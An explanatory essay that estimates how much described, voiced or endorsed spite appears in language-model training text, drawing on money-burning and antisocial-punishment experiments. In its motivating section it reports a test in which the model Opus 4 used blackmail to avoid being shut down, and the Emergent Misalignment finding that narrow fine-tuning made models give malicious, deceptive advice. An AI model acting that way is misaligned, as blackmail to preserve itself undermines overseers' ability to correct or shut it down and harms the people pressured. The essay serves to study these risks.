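# Estimating how much spite language-model training text contains from evidence about human behavior

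## The question and the quantities it compares

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. It first learns this from a very large body of writing, called its training text or corpus, which comes mostly from web pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open language model of that name, describes a corpus of about 6 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, make up 76.1% of it, and academic PDFs make up another 13.6%.

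Some of what people write describes, voices or approves of spite, the wish to see another person worse off as an end in itself. Finding every such passage among the trillions of words in training text is hard. We can estimate the amount indirectly by starting from evidence on how often people act spitefully, much of it from paid laboratory experiments, and then working out how those acts are reflected in what people write.

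### What counts as spite

Spite shows most clearly when harming someone brings no gain. A thief also leaves the victim worse off but would gladly take the same money if nobody had to lose it, whereas a spiteful person would refuse because they want the victim to lose.

This usage is close to that of *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023), a report by the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case outcomes of advanced AI. The report calls an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, the agent has an intrinsic motive to frustrate what others want. This definition includes a general taste for harming others, the wish to hurt people who have done wrong, and malice toward a particular group. The Center judges the general taste to be rare in humans, malice toward outsiders more widespread, and the wish to punish perceived wrongdoers ubiquitous. Any estimate of "human spite"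 therefore depends heavily on whether it includes revenge.

Revenge counts as spite when the avenger wants the harm for its own sake, but punishment meant to deter does not, because the harm is a means to an end. Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* and illustrate it with two animal experiments. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them. Capuchin monkeys removed it whenever the partner had more, regardless of how the partner got it. Watson and colleagues interpret the chimpanzees' behavior as punishment and the capuchins' as spite, though the capuchins' behavior could as easily be envy.

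Envy is the harder neighbor to separate. An envious person minds another's advantage and may lose interest once the other has fallen level. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, a review of economic experiments, use a simple formula that helps here. Person *i*'s satisfaction $U_i$ depends on their own payoff $\pi_i$ and on another person's payoff $\pi_j$:

$$U_i = (1-\alpha)\pi_i + \alpha\pi_j \quad \text{if } i \text{ has less than } j$$

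$$U_i = (1-\beta)\pi_i + \beta\pi_j \quad \text{if } i \text{ has at least as much as } j$$

A selfish person has α and β both at zero. Someone who dislikes inequality has a negative α and a positive β, and would pay to reduce a richer person's income or raise a poorer person's. Someone with both negative welcomes another person's loss, whoever is ahead. If both are −0.2, giving up a dollar lowers the person's satisfaction by 1.2 units and destroying a dollar of the other person's money raises it by 0.2, so they would pay a dollar to destroy more than six. Fehr and Charness label this type "envious/spiteful". In the classification they tabulate, the type also includes someone who would harm only people ahead of them (negative α, β at zero).

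*Spite and Development* (Fehr, Hoff and Kshetramade, 2008) instead defines spite as the desire to lower another's payoff merely to raise one's own relative payoff. Under this definition the harm serves a purpose, and a person who could improve their relative position in another way might be content to do that. Experiments seldom distinguish the two definitions, because anyone who pays one dollar to destroy three of someone else's also improves their relative position.

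That leaves retaliation, which repays harm, and pre-emptive retaliation, which answers harm that a person only expects. *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects* gives the two motives separate terms in a model of a game where two players decide at the same moment whether to destroy part of each other's money. With the symbol for beliefs changed to *q*, the model is:

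$$U_i = (1-bq)\pi_i + (S_i + R_i q)\,x_i - c\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the player destroys and 0 if not, *c* is the price of destroying, *q* is how likely the player thinks an attack is, and *b* is the fraction of the player's own money that an attack would destroy. $S_i$ is the satisfaction of destroying for its own sake, and $R_i$ is the wish to hit back. The first term does not depend on the player's own choice, so the player destroys whenever $S_i + R_i q$ exceeds *c*.

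If the price is 4, a player with $S_i = 5$ and $R_i = 0$ destroys the partner's money regardless of what they expect the partner to do. A player with $S_i = 0$ and $R_i = 10$ destroys it only if they think the chance of an attack is above 40%. An observer who sees only the missing money cannot tell these players apart. To separate them, an experimenter has to change *q*, for example by removing the partner's power to attack.

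### Why anyone asks

The Center on Long-Term Risk worries about spite in AI systems for two reasons. A spiteful agent minds mutual destruction less than other agents do, so it is more likely to choose conflict over a settlement. It may also deliberately cause suffering. The Center expects an agent's preferences to be more persistent than its other features, so a spiteful preference acquired in training could last.

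It lists four ways in which training might produce one:

- Spite might serve as a commitment device, since opponents give way to an agent that they believe will bear large costs to hurt them.
- It might be a direct proxy for reward where the training favors whoever beats the others.
- The system might infer it, correctly or incorrectly, from human preferences, or imitate it from human behavior.
- It might arise when a system generalizes badly from what it has learned, which could also magnify small pressures toward spite in the training data.

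The route through human preferences and behavior is the one that involves training text. The Center on Long-Term Risk's example is narrower, a system that imitates a person who often retaliates even when retaliation brings no benefit. But an appendix on human spite suggests that learning more about it might alert developers to spiteful tendencies in the data that humans provide. The Center's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) deals more directly with text. It emphasizes spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness more than the Center's earlier work did, and treats a model's possible characters as bundles of traits that occur together in the text it first learned from. If spite occurs with other traits in that text, training that brings out one of them could bring out spite as well.

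There is some evidence that the content of text can matter in this way. In a test scenario, Anthropic's model Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company now attributes the behavior mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. This is a developer's explanation of one behavior, and it concerns stories about AI, whereas most spite in text will be between people.

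Prompting a model may be an unreliable way to estimate how much spite its training text contained. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared a model's completions with people's answers from an earlier study by other researchers. Participants in that study had read about an employee who learns that colleagues have misled customers and either reports it or keeps quiet, and had written down why they thought he acted as he did. Depending on the version, between 8.5% and 16.3% of their answers attributed his conduct to a wish to hurt, shame or take revenge on the colleagues. Given the same scenario, the model Gemma 4 12B mentioned such a wish in 0% to 1% of its completions. When Wu and Shi added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, the share rose to between 55% and 93%. The model could therefore readily describe malice, but almost never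 did so without that cue. It had also been trained further after its initial training on text, as commercial assistants are, so the low rate is a poor measure of what the text contained.

### Described, voiced and endorsed spite

Text can carry spite in more than one way, and three invented examples show the difference.

- *Described:* "After losing the auction, Dora went round at night and poured bleach on the winner's roses."
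- *Voiced:* "I don't even want the house. I just want to be sure he never gets it."
- *Endorsed:* "Good for Dora. Some people deserve to have nice things ruined, even if nobody is better off for it."

A passage can be more than one of these at once. In a gloating confession, for example, the writer describes an act, expresses the wish behind it and approves of both.

A model could learn different things from descriptions of spite, voiced spite and endorsements of spite. It can learn from descriptions that people sometimes act spitefully, what tends to provoke them and what tends to follow. A court report or history book supplies that knowledge without suggesting that the act was good, and a model without it would predict human behavior badly. Voiced spite gives the model a spiteful speaker's words, which it can continue in the first person when a prompt resembles them. Endorsement links the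 act to approval, so it is the most directly relevant to which acts a model comes to treat as acceptable.

An experiment on later training suggests that such framing matters. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained models to write insecure computer code without telling the user it was insecure. The models then gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on matters unrelated to code. This wider misbehavior did not appear when the researchers changed the data so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The experiment used a narrow set of examples at a later stage of training, so it does not show whether framing matters as much when a model first reads trillions of words. It is still a good reason to count the three forms separately.

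### From acts to descriptions

For described spite, the step from life to text comes down to one formula. Suppose that a share *s* of all acts is spiteful, that somebody writes about a spiteful act with probability *p*, and that somebody writes about any other act with probability *r*. Out of *N* acts, *Nsp* spiteful ones and *N*(1 − *s*)*r* others reach the page. Dividing the one by the other gives the odds that a described act is spiteful:

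$$\text{odds in text} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{p}{r}$$

The first factor is the odds of spite in real life. The second is the overrepresentation ratio, which measures how much more readily people write about spiteful acts than about others. This is a form of reporting bias, the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Researchers have measured this gap for other kinds of events using word counts.

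In an invented example, one act in 1,000 is spiteful, so the odds in life are 1 to 999, and people write about spiteful acts 50 times as readily as about other acts. The odds in text are then 50 to 999, so 50 out of every 1,049 described acts are spiteful, or about 4.8%. This share depends heavily on the starting rate. With the same ratio of 50, a rate of one in 100 gives 34% of described acts, and a rate of one in 10,000 gives 0.5%.

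Using odds avoids errors when the ratio is large. If 0.1% of acts are spiteful and people write about them 1,000 times as readily as other acts, the formula puts them at about half of all described acts. Multiplying 0.1% by 1,000 would give 100%, which would leave no descriptions of other acts.

One notorious act can be described in thousands of articles, so *p* and *r* are better read as the average number of descriptions per act than as probabilities. Writers also guess at motives and can get them wrong. Some people in the whistleblower study saw a wish to harm in a story that gave the employee no grudge, and a writer who does the same describes an ordinary act as spiteful. A writer can also mistake a spiteful act for a principled one. The formula doesn't cover invented acts or wishes that nobody acted on, so fiction and voiced spite need separate estimates.

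### Adding up a corpus

A corpus mixes news, comments, fiction, reference works and much else, and each type will have its own rate of spite. The total is a weighted sum:

$$\text{spite share of corpus} = \sum_k w_k\, s_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of the text that belongs to type *k* and $s_k$ is the share of that type's text that carries spite. Described, voiced and endorsed spite each get their own sum.

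The weights are easier to estimate than the spite shares. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to sort a cleaned, 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into 24 formats. News articles made up 9.0% of the text, comment sections and forums 8.3%, and Wikipedia-style knowledge articles 3.6%. The table below combines these weights with invented spite shares. Its 2% weight for fiction is also invented.

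| Type of text | Share of corpus | Invented spite share | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 9.0% | 2% | 0.18 |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 3% | 0.25 |
| Fiction | 2.0% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6% | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| Everything else | 77.1% | 0.2% | 0.15 |
| Whole corpus | 100% | | 0.80 |

With these numbers, fiction contains a quarter of the spite but makes up only a fiftieth of the text. The rest of the text also matters because there is so much of it. Personal blogs are the largest format, at 22.9% of the sample. Raising their made-up spite share from 0.2% to 1% would add 0.18 percentage points to the overall share, as much as all the news contributes.

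Developers usually filter such a sample for quality before training on it, which changes the weight of each type of text. Wettig and colleagues measured the effect of two such filters. FineWeb-Edu, which keeps pages that a model rates as educational, cuts comment sections to 4.4% of the text and raises knowledge articles to 15.2%. DCLM-fasttext, which favors pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, raises comment sections to 12.4% and cuts news to 3.9%. With the invented spite shares and the fiction weight held fixed, the total falls to 0.69% under the first filter and rises to 0.83% under the second. These shifts are small compared with the uncertainty in the spite shares, and they do not account for what a filter does within a type, such as dropping the nastiest comments.

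### Mismatched denominators

The hardest problem is that the evidence from behavior and the evidence from text count different things.

Experimenters count the decisions of people they have just given a chance to do harm, and the result depends on what other options those people have. In Watson and colleagues' game, 8.38% of 346 participants paid to cut a stranger's earnings when the same slider would have let them raise those earnings. The researchers suspect that games offering only harm or inaction inflate the rate. Other figures classify people instead of counting decisions. Fehr and Charness report studies that class between 1.8% and 14% of people as envious or spiteful, but these percentages don't measure how often any of them acts on it. An average can also combine two very different groups. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated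 chances to do harm that was free and that the victim could not recognize as deliberate. Most people either did no harm at all or did as much as they could.

Nobody knows how often people get chances to harm others in everyday life. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people take one chance in ten and perform 200 acts a day that somebody could describe. If a safe and tempting chance comes once a day, about one act in 2,000 is spiteful. If it comes once a month, about one in 61,000 is. With a ratio of 50 in the formula, the same laboratory rate gives 2.4% of described acts in the first case and 0.08% in the second. People also have some control over how many chances they get. Those who dislike conflict can avoid it, while the few who enjoy doing harm can look for opportunities. An experiment that gives everyone the same number of chances removes that difference.

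The rate of spite in text also depends on whether it is measured per act, per document or per word. Academic PDFs make up 13.6% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 corpus but only 2.6% of the combined number of PDFs and web pages (84 million PDFs and 3.15 billion web pages), because the average PDF is nearly seven times as long as the average web page. A spite rate per document and a spite rate per word can differ just as widely. In the earlier example, where 4.8% of described acts are spiteful, if each page describes 20 acts and the spiteful ones are distributed at random, about 62% of pages contain at least one. If the spiteful acts are instead concentrated on pages that describe nothing else, only 4.8% of pages contain any. The weights from Wettig and colleagues are shares of tokens, so a rate per act or per page must be converted to a rate per token before it can be used in the sum. That conversion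 requires knowing how many words writers use to describe a spiteful act compared with any other act.

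## Money-burning experiments: how many people destroy others' earnings

Economists measure spite by letting people destroy a stranger's earnings when they gain nothing by it. These experiments are called money-burning games, or joy-of-destruction games when both players start with equal amounts. How often people destroy earnings in them is the most direct laboratory evidence on how common spiteful acts are. The rates vary widely between experiments, and much of the variation comes from how much the players have to fear from each other.

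### The game in the open and under cover

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, introduced the joy-of-destruction game with 40 students at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Each student had an anonymous partner, the same one throughout, and every round followed the same steps:

1. The student evaluated between one and three magazine advertisements, a number set by chance, and earned a fixed sum for each.
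2. The student chose how much of the partner's income to destroy, from nothing to 80 cents. Destroying was free and brought no gain. The partner made the same choice at the same time.
3. Both saw how much they had lost.

In the open version, only the partner could cause a loss. In the hidden version, each student also lost a random amount of income between nothing and €1.60, so victims usually could not tell whether their partner had added to the loss. They could be sure only if they lost more than €1.60.

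Students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and in 39.4% in the hidden one. Destruction soon faded in the open version, apart from a jump in the last round, but did not decline in the hidden one. A wish to even out incomes does not explain the results well, because students who had earned little, and could expect their partner to have more, destroyed no more than the others. Abbink and Sadrieh attributed the hidden destruction to a pleasure in being nasty, but acknowledged that pre-emptive retaliation could also explain it.

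These percentages are shares of decisions, all made by 40 people over eight or ten rounds. A few people who repeatedly destroyed others' earnings could account for much of the total. Repeated play also gives people a reason to retaliate if their own earnings were destroyed in earlier rounds.

*The moral costs of nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) removed the later rounds and made players pay to destroy money. Two players with equal amounts decided once, simultaneously, whether to spend money to reduce the other's payoff. Each unit spent destroyed five. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of joy-of-destruction experiments, reports that 10% of participants destroyed money in the open version and 25.8% did so when chance might have destroyed it anyway.

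Among those who destroyed their partner's money, 85.7% in the open version and 56.3% in the hidden one expected their partner to do the same to them. So about 1.4% of all participants in the open version and 11% in the hidden one destroyed money without expecting to lose any.

Even some of the 11% may have acted out of fear. In the model from the previous section, a player with no spite but a strong wish to hit back attacked once the chance of being attacked passed 40%. Someone who put the chance at 45% would attack, yet would truthfully say that they expected their partner to leave the money alone. Relying on stated expectations could also undercount spite, since a person who has just destroyed a stranger's money has a reason to believe that the stranger would have done the same.

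### The average over 95 studies

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, combined 95 studies covering 24,086 participants in 38 countries. They counted any reduction of another player's income that offered no prospect of financial gain, so their figures include reductions motivated by envy, retaliation and the pursuit of status as well as spite. On average, participants destroyed money in about 30% of the decisions where they could, and destroyed about 20% of the amount available.

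| Type of game | Decisions to destroy | Share of possible amount destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Vendetta games | 60% | 51% |
| Contests with sabotage | 48% | 15% |
| Coordination games (such as first strikes) | 39% | 39% |
| Joy-of-destruction games | 34% | 29% |
| Allocation games | 25% | 21% |
| Other money-burning games | 23% | 16% |
| Social dilemmas with counter-punishment | 14% | 6% |
| All games | 30% | 20% |

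In a vendetta game, two players take turns and can pay to take some of the other's money or chance of winning a prize. Karakostas and colleagues include it because a self-interested player who thought ahead would not steal back. In a social dilemma with counter-punishment, people first play a game that tests their willingness to cooperate, such as paying into a common fund. They can then pay to fine one another, and anyone fined can fine back. Both games allow revenge, but the rate is 60% in the vendetta game and 14% in the social dilemma. Karakostas and colleagues suggest that attacking feels less wrong in a game built around it, and that a game about cooperation prompts people to cooperate.

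The 95% confidence interval for the overall average is narrow, from 27% to 32%, but rates in single treatments (the versions of a game within a study) ranged from 0% to 88%. The average depends on which experiments economists happened to run. Only three of the 95 studies used vendetta games, for example, and the average would have been higher if more had. The average is therefore not an estimate of how often any population behaves spitefully.

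Karakostas and colleagues also measured how features of the experiments moved the rate:

- **Being watched:** The rate was about 15 percentage points lower when people other than the victim could see the choice. Only four treatments tested this, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Visibility to the victim alone made no clear difference.
- **Setting:** Field experiments, which researchers run outside the laboratory, had rates about 15 points higher than laboratory ones. In joy-of-destruction and other money-burning games, online experiments were also higher, by about 17 points.
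- **Method of asking:** Some researchers use the strategy method, in which participants state in advance what they would do in each possible case. It raised the rate by about 6 points across all games, though the evidence for this is weak, and it more clearly raised the amount destroyed.

Selective publication does not seem to have inflated the figures. In joy-of-destruction games, the average destruction rate was 42% in unpublished treatments and 30% in published ones. A more serious worry is that people with only one decision to make may destroy money just to have something to do. Karakostas and colleagues cite an experiment that tried to control for this and still found destruction, but Jeon and Mago describe another in which destruction fell substantially when participants also had a second activity, as people nearly always do in everyday life.

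### Sorting people by motive

Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, designed an experiment to separate the motives that the average mixes together. Their 300 participants were undergraduates, mostly Czech and Slovak students of economics or business. Each took part in three linked decisions, without knowing in advance what the later ones would be:

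- In the *simultaneous decision*, both players had 60 Czech crowns (about €2.30) and could burn 30 of the other's at no cost. This is the standard game.
- In the *conditional decision*, players had a new partner and said whether they would burn 30 crowns if that partner had chosen to burn in the standard game, and whether they would if the partner had not.
- In the *inactive-partner decision*, players had only 30 crowns and could burn 30 of the 60 belonging to someone who had no power over them.

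The last two decisions sort people into four types:

| Type | Partner burned | Partner did not burn | Partner inactive but richer | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Leave | Leave | Leave | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | Burn | Leave | Leave | 45.0% |
| Inequality-averse | Burn | Leave | Burn | 6.0% |
| Spiteful | Burn | Burn | Burn | 1.7% |

The remaining 2% made choices that fit no type, such as burning in the standard game and then refusing to burn regardless of what the partner had done. Pairing people with an inactive partner distinguishes those who are reciprocal from those who are inequality-averse. Burning a richer partner's money makes incomes more equal, but it isn't retaliation, because the partner has not acted and cannot act.

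The spiteful group had five members out of 300 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 3.8%, so the true rate among such students could easily be a third of the estimate or twice as high. Staněk and colleagues also group together people who enjoy doing harm and people who want to finish ahead. Only the first are spiteful in the sense used here, and the experiment does not show how many of the five enjoyed doing harm.

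Free burning reveals even a faint wish to harm, but its weakness is that a purely selfish player has no reason to choose either way. An indifferent student who tossed a coin for each of the four choices (the conditional decision contains two) would have a 1 in 16 chance of looking spiteful and a 10 in 16 chance of looking inconsistent. If all six inconsistent students chose this way, the sample probably included about ten coin-tossers, and on average fewer than one of them would look spiteful. Random choice is therefore unlikely to explain most of the five students who looked spiteful. Those five also scored significantly lower than the others on an empathy questionnaire, which would be surprising if they had chosen at random.

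Indifferent people with a consistent habit are harder to detect. Someone who left the money alone because the choice made no difference to them would count as nice, and someone who simply copied the partner would count as reciprocal. The 45% figure for reciprocity also comes from the strategy method, which may raise rates of destruction. It is less certain than the finding that few students burned a peaceful partner's money.

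In the standard game, 26 students burned money, which the paper reports as 8.6%. Fifteen of them were reciprocal, two inequality-averse, five spiteful and four inconsistent. Among the reciprocal and inequality-averse students, each additional percentage point in the expected chance of an attack raised the chance of burning by about half a percentage point. The hidden version made no significant difference, although the experiment had a 93% chance of detecting an effect as large as Abbink and Herrmann's. The increase they found when burning was hidden is therefore a poor basis for a general estimate of concealed spite.

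The students' answers also suggest that rates vary so much between experiments because they depend on what people expect of each other. If all the students had been sure of being attacked, the reciprocal, inequality-averse and spiteful ones, about 53% of the sample, would have burned money, compared with only the spiteful 1.7% if all had been sure they wouldn't be attacked. With mixed expectations, the same students could have produced almost any rate in between.

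### When the victim cannot strike back

Another way to remove fear is to let only one player destroy. *Trust on the brink of Armageddon* (Abbink and de Haan, 2014) uses this approach in a harsher, first-strike game. Two players build up earnings over many rounds, and one or both players can "deactivate" the other. The victim loses everything earned so far, earns much less afterwards and can no longer strike back. According to Jeon and Mago, the destruction rate was 77.8% when both players had this power, and nobody used it when only one player had it.

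Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi got a similar result in a single-round experiment, which Jeon and Mago also review. About half of the participants struck when both sides could, and 4% did when only they could. When the researchers offered a way to block an attack, most of those who had previously struck chose the defense instead, which suggests that they had struck to protect themselves rather than to hurt their partner.

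Two other one-sided experiments found more destruction. In *Destructor Game* (Kessler, Ruiz-Martos and Skuse, 2012), only one player in each pair could destroy the other's earnings, and 15.5% of those players did. Jeon and Mago, working with Chowdhury, found a rate of about 11% in an online game with American participants.

Differences in design could explain some of the range from zero to 15.5%. In the first-strike game, the attacker pays to take away everything the victim has earned, which is more than a mildly spiteful person may want. In the American experiment, destruction was free and took place online, and both tend to go with higher rates of destruction. None of these samples is large or representative enough for its figure to be taken as the rate of human spite.

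Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024), in *Nastiness in Groups*, ruled out fear as a motive in a different way and tested whether people are nastier in groups. In their first experiment, 795 Slovak students could pay 50 cents to destroy €5 of an anonymous partner's €10. The main measure was what students chose to do if the partner had left the student's money alone. Revenge and fear could not explain destruction in that case, and neither could a dislike of inequality, since destroying the money made two equal players unequal.

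Of the students who decided alone, 4% chose to destroy others' earnings. The rate was 13% among students in anonymous groups of three, who knew that the experimenters would apply one member's choice at random and that nobody would learn whose it was. It was 7% when group members could see each other's choices, and 2% when they had to discuss the decision and agree. In the few groups where most members had wanted to destroy earnings, the discussion nearly always ended in a decision not to.

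Bauer and colleagues repeated the comparison with 4,243 adults representative of the Slovak population. The rate rose from 13% for people deciding alone to 21% for those deciding under the cover of a group. In a third experiment, with another representative sample, the partner was passive and participants could pay to help as well as to harm. Of those deciding alone, 3.3% paid to harm, compared with 5.2% of those under the cover of a group. Excluding people who failed attention checks lowered the 3.3% to 2.8%, so careless clicking may explain a little of the harm.

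The drop from 13% to 3.3% means the standard game may overstate spite. Bauer and colleagues suggest that people who can only harm or do nothing may take the game to be about conflict, or may see an active partner as an opponent. In their follow-up, 808 people all faced a passive partner, and the rate was 4% without the option to help and 3.2% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Making the partner passive may therefore have mattered more than adding the option to help. Watson and colleagues found a rate of 8.38% in a game that also allowed kindness, so an option to help does not always bring the rate as low as 3.3%.

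### Whether the remaining harm is spite

Jeon and Mago conclude that some destruction is intrinsically motivated. They argue that fear, fairness and gain cannot explain all of it, because it persists when it costs money, when both players start with the same amount and when the victim cannot retaliate. The one-sided experiments support this conclusion, since in two of the four, more than one person in ten destroyed earnings without any threat. Staněk and colleagues' results are also compatible with it, because they found some spiteful students, though only five. The researchers disagree mainly about how much of the destruction in standard games such people account for.

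Even harm with no outside motive need not be spite. Jeon and Mago's own model separates the satisfaction of destroying from the satisfaction of the damage done. Leaving out comparisons of income and the wish to retaliate, a person's net benefit from destroying is

$$\alpha + \beta\delta - c$$

where α is the pleasure of the act itself, δ is the amount destroyed, β is the pleasure taken in each unit of the victim's loss, and *c* is the price. (The previous section used the same two letters for different quantities.) Spite belongs in β. The pleasure in α could be curiosity, boredom or the appeal of having an effect.

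Suppose the price is 1 and the damage is 5. A person with α = 3 and β = 0 gains 2 by destroying, and so does a person with α = 0 and β = 0.6. If the damage falls to 1 and the price stays at 1, the first person still gains 2 and keeps destroying, but the second would lose 0.4 and so stops. Researchers therefore can't distinguish these two people using a game with one fixed amount to destroy.

There is some evidence for motives of the first kind. In a field experiment in Namibia that Jeon and Mago describe, 16% of those who destroyed money also made above-average contributions to a common fund. Some people may want to affect others' outcomes, whether for better or worse. So the destruction rates in one-sided games are better read as upper estimates of the spite those games bring out.

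### Which rate to carry over to text

The experiments give base rates for several kinds of behavior. The rates all come from choices with real money at stake. Most participants were European, which matters because rates differ between societies.

| What counts as spiteful | Rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Any destruction without material gain | About 30% of decisions | Karakostas and colleagues |
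| Free destruction in one standard game | 8.6% of students | Staněk and colleagues |
| Costly destruction of a peaceful partner's money | 4% of students, 13% of adults | Bauer and colleagues |
| Destruction of a powerless partner's money | 0% to 15.5% of participants | Four one-sided experiments |
| The same, with an option to help | 3.3% of adults | Bauer and colleagues |
| Destruction in every situation offered | 1.7% of students | Staněk and colleagues |

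Any estimate for text depends heavily on whether it uses the first row or the last. The invented figures used earlier assume that each person has one safe chance to do harm and performs 200 describable acts a day, and that writers report spiteful acts 50 times as readily as other acts. If people take 30% of their chances, 0.15% of all acts and 7% of described acts are spiteful. If a spiteful 1.7% of people take every chance and everyone else takes none, 0.42% of described acts are spiteful, about a seventeenth as much.

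The choice of rate also affects what we can infer from a sample of text. Suppose a reader judges 5% of the acts described in a sample to be spiteful. To produce that share, writers would have to favor spiteful acts by a factor of about 35 if the 30% rate is right, or about 620 if the 1.7% rate is right. The first factor suggests a moderate preference for writing about conflict, and the second an extreme one.

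Theczount of spite in text and the rate of spiteful behavior should use the same definition. A reader who counts every pointless act of destruction as spiteful, including revenge and attacks made out of fear, should compare the result with the broad rate, while a reader who counts only unprovoked malice should use the narrow one. Comparing a broad count of text with a narrow rate of behavior would make writers appear far more drawn to spite than they are. The narrow count is harder to make, because news reports often describe what someone destroyed but not what they feared.

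The broad and narrow rates also suggest different patterns in where spite will appear. Nearly half of Staněk and colleagues' students were willing to burn money in return, so retaliatory harm should appear wherever people feel threatened and depend more on the situation than on the person. Unconditional spite was concentrated in five students, 1.7% of the sample, who did 19% of the burning in the standard game. Kimbrough and Reiss's all-or-nothing results suggest a similar divide.

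When so few people are responsible, the amount of spite depends more on how often they have the chance to act than on how often the average person does. If the spiteful 1.7% sought out ten chances a day while everyone else had one, there would be ten times as many unconditionally spiteful acts, and these would rise from 0.42% to about 4% of described acts in the example. The amount of voiced spite also depends on how much these few people write, which no money-burning game measures.

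## Punishing cooperators in sixteen cities: which societies the text comes from

The destruction rates in money-burning games come mostly from European participants, and training text also comes from some societies far more than others. If willingness to harm varies between societies, an estimate for training text has to use rates from the societies the text comes from. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the same experiment with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities and found large differences in antisocial punishment, which means paying to reduce the earnings of someone who contributed at least as much as oneself to a common fund.

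### The game and the spread

The students played a public-goods game in groups of four, which stayed together for ten rounds. Each round had three steps:

1. Each student received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund. Every token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so contributing helped the group but cost the contributor money.
2. Everyone saw what the others had contributed.
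3. Each student could give each of the others up to ten deduction points. A point cost the punisher one token and the target three. Nobody learned who had punished them.

Suppose three members contribute all 20 tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The free rider ends up with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each. If a contributor spends 5 tokens on punishing the free rider, the contributor is left with 19 and the free rider with 29. If the free rider instead spends 5 tokens on punishing a contributor, which is antisocial punishment, the free rider is left with 39 and the contributor with 9.

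The table lists the cities from the least antisocial punishment to the most. Average spending on antisocial punishment ranged from 0 to 1.2 tokens per opportunity. By comparison, Boston students spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing someone who had contributed at least 11 tokens less than they had.

| City | Main language | Average contribution with punishment | Without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
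| Boston | English | 18.0 | 9.3 |
| Melbourne | English | 14.1 | 4.9 |
| Nottingham | English | 15.0 | 6.9 |
| St. Gallen | German | 16.7 | 10.1 |
| Chengdu | Chinese | 13.9 | 8.0 |
| Zurich | German | 16.2 | 9.3 |
| Bonn | German | 14.5 | 9.2 |
| Copenhagen | Danish | 17.7 | 11.5 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | Russian, Ukrainian | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Seoul | Korean | 14.7 | 7.9 |
| Istanbul | Turkish | 7.1 | 5.4 |
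| Minsk | Russian | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| Samara | Russian | 11.7 | 9.7 |
| Riyadh | Arabic | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Athens | Greek | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Muscat | Arabic | 9.9 | 10.0 |

The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, which is punishing people who contributed as much as the punisher or more, than in punishment of free riders. In some cities, students punished both groups equally harshly. Being able to punish nearly doubled contributions in Boston but did not raise them in Riyadh, Athens and Muscat. Herrmann and colleagues found harsher antisocial punishment in countries where the rule of law is weak and where people are more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging.

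### How much of it is spite

*Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) reanalyzed the same data by sorting the students by whom they punished. In Boston, 41% punished nobody, 45% punished only low contributors, 10% punished both low and high contributors, and 4% punished only high contributors. In Athens, 11% punished nobody, 10% punished only low contributors, and 55% punished both. If the four types cover everyone in Athens, as they do in Boston, the remaining 24% punished only high contributors. The share of students who punished high contributors therefore ran from 14% in Boston to about 79% in Athens. Each student had 30 chances to punish over the game, so these shares of students are not comparable with rates per decision.

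The reanalysis labels students who punished in both directions "norm-keepers", on the view that they were punishing anyone who departed from their own level of contribution. But a person who wanted everyone else to be worse off would also punish in both directions. A norm-keeper should punish more the further the target's contribution is above their own, whereas someone who wants to harm everyone has no reason to. In a new experiment with 192 students in Haifa, which the same paper reports, punishment increased with the distance in either direction, as it should for norm-keepers, but in most of the original 16 cities, antisocial punishment fell as the target's contribution rose. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that some antisocial punishment may have been meant to make people contribute more, which would not be spite.

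The researchers considered revenge the most likely motive in most cities, because students who were punished in one round handed out more antisocial punishment in the next. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* disputes this. The link was statistically significant in only two of the eight cities with the most antisocial punishment, Samara and Seoul, but in five of the cities with little. The Haifa experiment tested the explanation by reshuffling some groups so that no two students met twice, which made revenge on a particular person impossible. Antisocial punishment did not fall significantly. This is weak evidence against revenge, because the reshuffled version had only five independent observations and an angry student may punish whoever comes next.

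The definition also includes some behavior that few people would call punishing cooperators. A student who contributes nothing and punishes another who contributes nothing counts as antisocial, because the target contributed just as much. Andrews (2025), in *Who punishes?*, avoided this by using the target's absolute contribution. In most cities, each extra token contributed reduced the punishment received by 0.05 to 0.10 tokens. Riyadh and Muscat were the only cities where contributing more made no significant difference. People who contributed nothing sometimes punished cooperators, but they punished other free riders more often.

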